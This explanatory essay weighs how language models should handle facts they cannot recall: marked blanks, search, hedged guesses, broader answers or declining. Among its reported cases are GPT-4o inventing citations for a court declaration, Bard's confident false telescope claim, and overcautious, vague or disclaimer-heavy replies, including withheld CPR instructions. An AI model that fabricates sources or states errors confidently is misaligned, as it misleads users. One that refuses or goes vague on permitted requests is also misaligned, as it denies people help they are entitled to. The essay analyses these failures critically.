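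Placeholders can remain in the final document. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 false citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and classed two as placeholders. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and ended "URL or arXiv ID to be updated". Several expert reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) lists a published workshop paper that still contained the identifier "arXiv:2304.xxxxx".

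A model can also fill a placeholder with made-up details. The Stanford misinformation researcher Jeff Hancock put "[cite]" in his notes for a court declaration to remind himself to add references, then pasted the notes into GPT-4o. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations*, Hancock says the model seems to have treated the reminder as a command and made up citations. He had meant to cite two articles that he knew well, one of which he had written.

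A safe placeholder is easy to see and search for, shows a person what to find, and can't be mistaken for a real value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models to write "#" when they can't find a required piece of text. But if the field has a fixed list of options and no default, they must enter the first option, which can be mistaken for a real value. For example, a missing country could become Afghanistan on a form that lists countries alphabetically.

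| Placeholder | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Section 42" | It looks like a real section |
| "arXiv:2304.xxxxx" | It is easy to overlook and doesn't say which paper to find |
| "[cite]" | It doesn't say what the citation should support |
| "[TO FIND: title and section of the New Zealand act that requires companies to report data breaches]" | Someone still has to fill it in |

If every blank starts with the same marker, such as "[TO FIND:", a program can block the document from being published or filed while any remain. A similar check can stop software from starting while a setting still contains a placeholder. Anyone who passes the draft to another model should tell it to fill a blank only if it can cite a source.

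### Choosing what to do about the missing statute

Suppose a lawyer asks a model to draft a court filing that cites New Zealand's breach-reporting law, and the model is only 30% confident in "section 114". We can compare its choices by how much of the lawyer's time each would cost on average, using made-up figures:

- A wrong citation costs 300 minutes to put right.
- Filling a marked blank takes 10 minutes.
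- A question takes 5 minutes to deal with, and the lawyer knows the section 20% of the time.
- A search takes 1 minute. It finds the right section 94% of the time, nothing 5% of the time and a wrong section 1% of the time.

| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write "section 114" from memory | 0.70 × 300 | 210 minutes |
| Ask, then leave a blank if the lawyer doesn't know | 5 + 0.80 × 10 | 13 minutes |
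| Leave a blank | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Search, then leave a blank if nothing turns up | 1 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 300 | 4.5 minutes |

The model should search, and leave a marked blank if the search fails. Citing the section from memory would be better than searching only if the chance of error were below 1.5%. Most of the downside of searching comes from the 1% of results that are wrong, so the section is worth checking against the text of the act.

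Asking makes more sense when only the user has the answer. If the lawyer hadn't said which country's law applied, no search could settle that, and the model should ask before looking for a statute.

The decision changes if the agent also has to submit a breach report through an online form that requires a customer number. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent should act only if it has seen that its assumptions hold, the user has confirmed them, or it discloses the doubt while the action can still be undone. A marked blank in a draft meets the last condition because the lawyer can fill it before filing. The agent may be unable to withdraw a submitted report, so it should first look for the number in the company's records. If it finds two customers with the same name, it should ask the lawyer which one they mean before submitting the form.

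## Is it better to hedge a guess, give a broader answer or decline?

Sometimes a model can't search, or searches and finds nothing, and the user wants an answer now instead of a blank to fill in later. If the model is 30% confident that Alistair MacLean wrote *The Golden Gate* and 95% confident that a Scottish novelist did, it can name MacLean and say it is unsure, say only that the author is a Scottish novelist, or decline to answer. There is a good argument for each choice, and developers' written rules don't fully settle which is best.

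### The case for a hedged guess

Yona and colleagues want models to keep giving uncertain answers, but with "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the doubt expressed in each answer should match how likely the model is to contradict that answer on another attempt. A model should say "I'm sure it was MacLean" if nearly every attempt would name MacLean, and "it may have been MacLean" if many would not.

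Yona and colleagues mainly argue that a model withholds right answers when it declines. If a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 60% on each of 100 questions, declining them all avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. Hedging them all gives the user 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, all with a warning. Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, so they call the hedged ones hypotheses. The new label helps users only if they treat a hedged answer as something to check.

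They reply to three objections:

- Work on expressing doubt could distract developers from making models more knowledgeable. Yona and colleagues want both, and note that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge.
- Users may prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. The reply is that a model can mark just the doubtful date or line of code, and that the proposal does not cover creative writing.
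- Better probes might find a signal of truth inside models, which would make hedging less necessary. Yona and colleagues support the search but doubt that one such signal covers every obscure fact, whereas models already have usable signals of confidence.

A hedge should also reflect the reason for the doubt. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The first prompts the user to clarify the question, and the second prompts them to look up the answer. The second is right when a model knows that something exists but cannot identify it, and it works best if the model also clearly states that the thing exists.

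### The case for a broader answer

Ellinger and Groh point out that hedging Einstein's birth date as "probably March 10, 1879" leaves the factual claim unchanged. The hedge also hides which part of the date is in doubt. Einstein was born on March 14, so anyone who repeats the date without "probably" says something false. The broader answer, "Einstein was born in 1879", stays true when repeated.

Goren and colleagues give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed in February 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Other telescopes had done so years earlier, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake drew attention. Adding "probably" would have left the error in place, whereas dropping the claim to be first would have made the sentence true and still worth reading.

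For dates, the two positions are close, since Yona and colleagues allow a hedge on one detail and Ellinger and Groh would combine both approaches. Names are harder because a model can't make "Alistair MacLean" less specific by removing part of it, the way it can drop the day from a date and keep the year. It could say "a Scottish novelist, possibly Alistair MacLean", which gives the user everything that either approach would. ("Probably" would overstate a confidence of 30%.) The drawback is that the reply includes a name that is more likely wrong than right.

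### The case for declining

Few researchers defend refusal as a general policy. Kalai and colleagues come closest, since their penalties for errors make "I don't know" the better answer at low confidence. Their argument applies to every kind of question, and they don't consider hedged guesses separately.

Hedging is a particular problem for citations because people copy them. A lawyer who asks for a case will paste its name into a draft without the words "I think it may be", so the next reader sees an ordinary citation. Suppose 30% of a model's guessed citations are right, and users drop the hedge and skip the check one time in five. Then 14% of its guesses end up as false citations in someone's document, whereas declining would produce none.

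The evidence for this argument is indirect. Most invented references in biology preprints survived peer review, so later readers can't be relied on to catch them. According to the review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak. The argument depends on how often people drop a hedge when they copy a reference, and neither finding shows this.

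A model can decline to give a citation and still help the user find the source. "I can't cite the section, but you could search New Zealand's legislation site for 'privacy' and 'notifiable breach'" gives the lawyer most of the help a guess would, and can't be mistaken for a citation.

### What readers do with a hedge

Whether a hedged guess misleads anyone depends on its readers. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on nearly 90% of the plain openings to an AI's replies but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones.

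In a longer version, participants saw full answers from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin over 50 rounds. In each round, they chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up, then learned whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. When Marvin sounded sure of every right answer and hedged every wrong one, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

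Two other groups used an agent whose wording was miscalibrated in five of the first 20 rounds. In one group, the agent stated wrong answers with certainty. Participants chose well 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the later rounds, although the agent's wording had become reliable by then. They also began relying on hedged answers more often than the control group did (9% compared with 3%). In the other group, the agent hedged answers that were right. Participants chose well only 66% of the time at first but recovered to 98%. Confident errors therefore harmed people's choices for longer than needless hedging did, and also made people worse at interpreting hedges.

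Each group had 25 participants, all in the United States. Once Marvin became reliable, its hedges perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, which no real model's hedges do. Participants also varied greatly in how they interpreted phrases between certainty and doubt, and many honest hedges would use such phrases.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging lowered users' confidence and led them to accept fewer answers, but did not make users more accurate. It also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people saw the AI's confidence scores. They accepted high-confidence advice more often, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

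Marvin's game may differ because its players could always look up the answer freely. Someone who asks for a missing name rarely knows it already, so a hedge helps them mainly if they can check the guess.

The effect also varies in size and may vary in direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, who were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust.

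Researchers also disagree about how a model should express doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues that models need to imitate the ways people express doubt to some degree, because people find these intuitive. Zhou and colleagues would rather design wording that makes people think and check, even if it differs from how people talk.

All these comparisons set more confident wording against less confident wording. They don't show how readers would treat "a Scottish novelist".

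### Do readers prefer the vaguer text?

Goren and colleagues compared 100 original replies with versions in which their method had made doubtful claims less specific. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged each pair three times without knowing which reply was which. It was told to pick the reply that would be more useful to the person asking, considering both accuracy and relevant detail, and it could consult up to two web pages. The majority verdict favoured the edited reply in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties.

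The result depended heavily on which model had written the text:

| Writer | Edited text preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

In many of GPT-5.2's losses, the judges found the two versions about equally accurate, so the edit had removed detail without improving accuracy. GPT-5.2 was the strongest of the five models, and today's leading models know more than it did. The preference for vaguer text may therefore shrink or reverse as models improve, at least on questions they mostly get right.

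There is little evidence about human preferences. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the AI judges' majority verdict on 25. This suggests the AI judges' verdicts weren't unusual, but one person's judgments can't show what users in general want.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

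OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Both changes matter for missing names, since a question about "the" US breach statute rests on a false premise. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The update also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the old ranking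 is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's aims.

A model can't follow that ranking directly, because it doesn't know in advance whether its answer is right. It has to weigh each outcome by its probability, and for that it needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just their order. Suppose each step in the ranking is worth one point, from 2 for a confident right answer to −2 for a confident wrong one. Then hedging is never the best choice, because a plain answer scores higher on average when the model is more than 50% confident, and declining scores higher when it is less confident than that.

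Hedging has a role only if confident errors are especially bad. If they cost 4 points, a hedged name scores best between 50% and 75% confidence, compared with naming plainly or declining. The ranking also has no place for a broader answer. If we give a right one 1 point and a wrong one −4, the replies about *The Golden Gate* compare like this:

| Reply | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
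| "Alistair MacLean" | 0.30 × 2 − 0.70 × 4 | −2.20 |
| "Possibly Alistair MacLean" | 0.30 × 1 − 0.70 × 1 | −0.40 |
| "I don't know" | | 0 |
| "A Scottish novelist" | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 | 0.75 |

These values are made up, and changing them can change the result in the last row. If the nationality is of so little use to the user that a right answer is worth only 0.2 points, the broader answer scores −0.01 and declining is slightly better.

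Anthropic's rules are similar to OpenAI's but address vagueness more directly. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge what it doesn't know and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also discourages deliberate vagueness and notes that a model can decline openly without being vague.

In 2024, Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message, told the model how to cite papers and books. Whenever it cited one, it was to warn users that it might have hallucinated the citation and that they should check it. Yona and colleagues criticize this kind of uniform hedge. The warning is accurate about the model's overall record, but it doesn't help a user with ten references decide which one to check first.

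Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the Spec in 72% of test cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points, an average of fewer than three each, so it can't show much about any one rule, such as when to hedge. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had each developer's older models judge their own compliance with that developer's rules. The scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

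Ahmed and colleagues also found a rule whose wording led judges to prefer a vaguer reply than the situation needed. An OpenAI rule on imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the instructions could save a life.

### The costs of vagueness

A reply can be too vague to be useful. Goren and colleagues tried their method on a question about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. The original answer suggested that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or simply busy. With a confidence threshold of 75, this became "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion." In an answer about life under weaker gravity, a threshold of 90 left the prediction that transportation "would shift toward transport modes". Both questions ask for speculation, so there were few factual claims to check, and a list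 of possibilities was the useful part of the answer.

Vagueness can also look like evasion unless the model adds that it doesn't remember the name, but a dozen such remarks make a long reply tedious. OpenAI's March 2026 release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant list fewer unnecessary caveats as an improvement, along with less "overly declarative phrasing". Making both improvements requires a model that can distinguish necessary caveats from unnecessary ones.

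The least visible harm is to people and places with little written about them. Ellinger and Groh warn that their training method may lead models to give broader answers, or to decline more often, for underrepresented entities and regions. This is likely with any method that ties detail to confidence, because models recall facts from little-read pages less often. A student might get a name and a date when asking about a French minister, but only "a politician active in the 1970s" when asking about a minister in Chad. Ellinger and Groh built their date and place questions around prominent people and tested only in English, so the size of the gap is unknown.

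Inventing details for the second student would not serve them better, because it would only hide the gap in what the model knows. But a developer who measures only overall accuracy would miss that some users get less specific answers than others. Reporting how specific a model's true answers are by region and language would reveal this, and search would help wherever the facts are online.

### Choosing by case

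The best reply depends on what the user will do with it and on who gets hurt if it is wrong.

| Case | Suggested reply when search is unavailable | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Casual question about a novel's author | "A Scottish novelist, possibly Alistair MacLean" | Mostly judgement |
| Citation for a court filing | "A New Zealand statute requires this", with a marked blank for the title and section | Evidence that false citations reach courts and journals, and judgement that users would drop a hedge |
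| Source for a medical claim | The claim, how sure the model is of it, and no guessed paper | Evidence that citations can raise trust without good support, and judgement about the harm |
| Accusation against a living person | No guessed name, hedged or not | Judgement |

In the casual case, a wrong guess does little harm, and the name may be enough to remind the user who wrote the book. A model that is 80% confident could reasonably drop the description and say "I think it was Alistair MacLean."

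When answering a medical question, a model can doubt the fact itself or its source. It may be sure that a drug interacts with grapefruit juice but not know which paper established it, and a single "probably" would not show which of the two is in doubt. A broader answer can be correct but dangerous to act on, such as a range of doses that includes the right one. Searching is much better than hedging, giving a broader answer or declining. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, introduced in November, that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations.

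Naming a living person can harm them even when the guess is hedged. If a user asks which local councillor resigned over missing funds, "possibly Jane Smith" links a particular person to a crime, and readers may remember the name after they forget it was a guess. A broader answer, such as "the councillor for the harbour ward", can do the same if it fits only one person. If the model recalls reports of a resignation, it can say so and add that it can't say who resigned. The caution about biographies that Brzezinka found in Gemma-4-12B extended to some famous athletes, whose records are public and harmless to repeat. Caution about names therefore works better when it depends on what the user is asking about the person.
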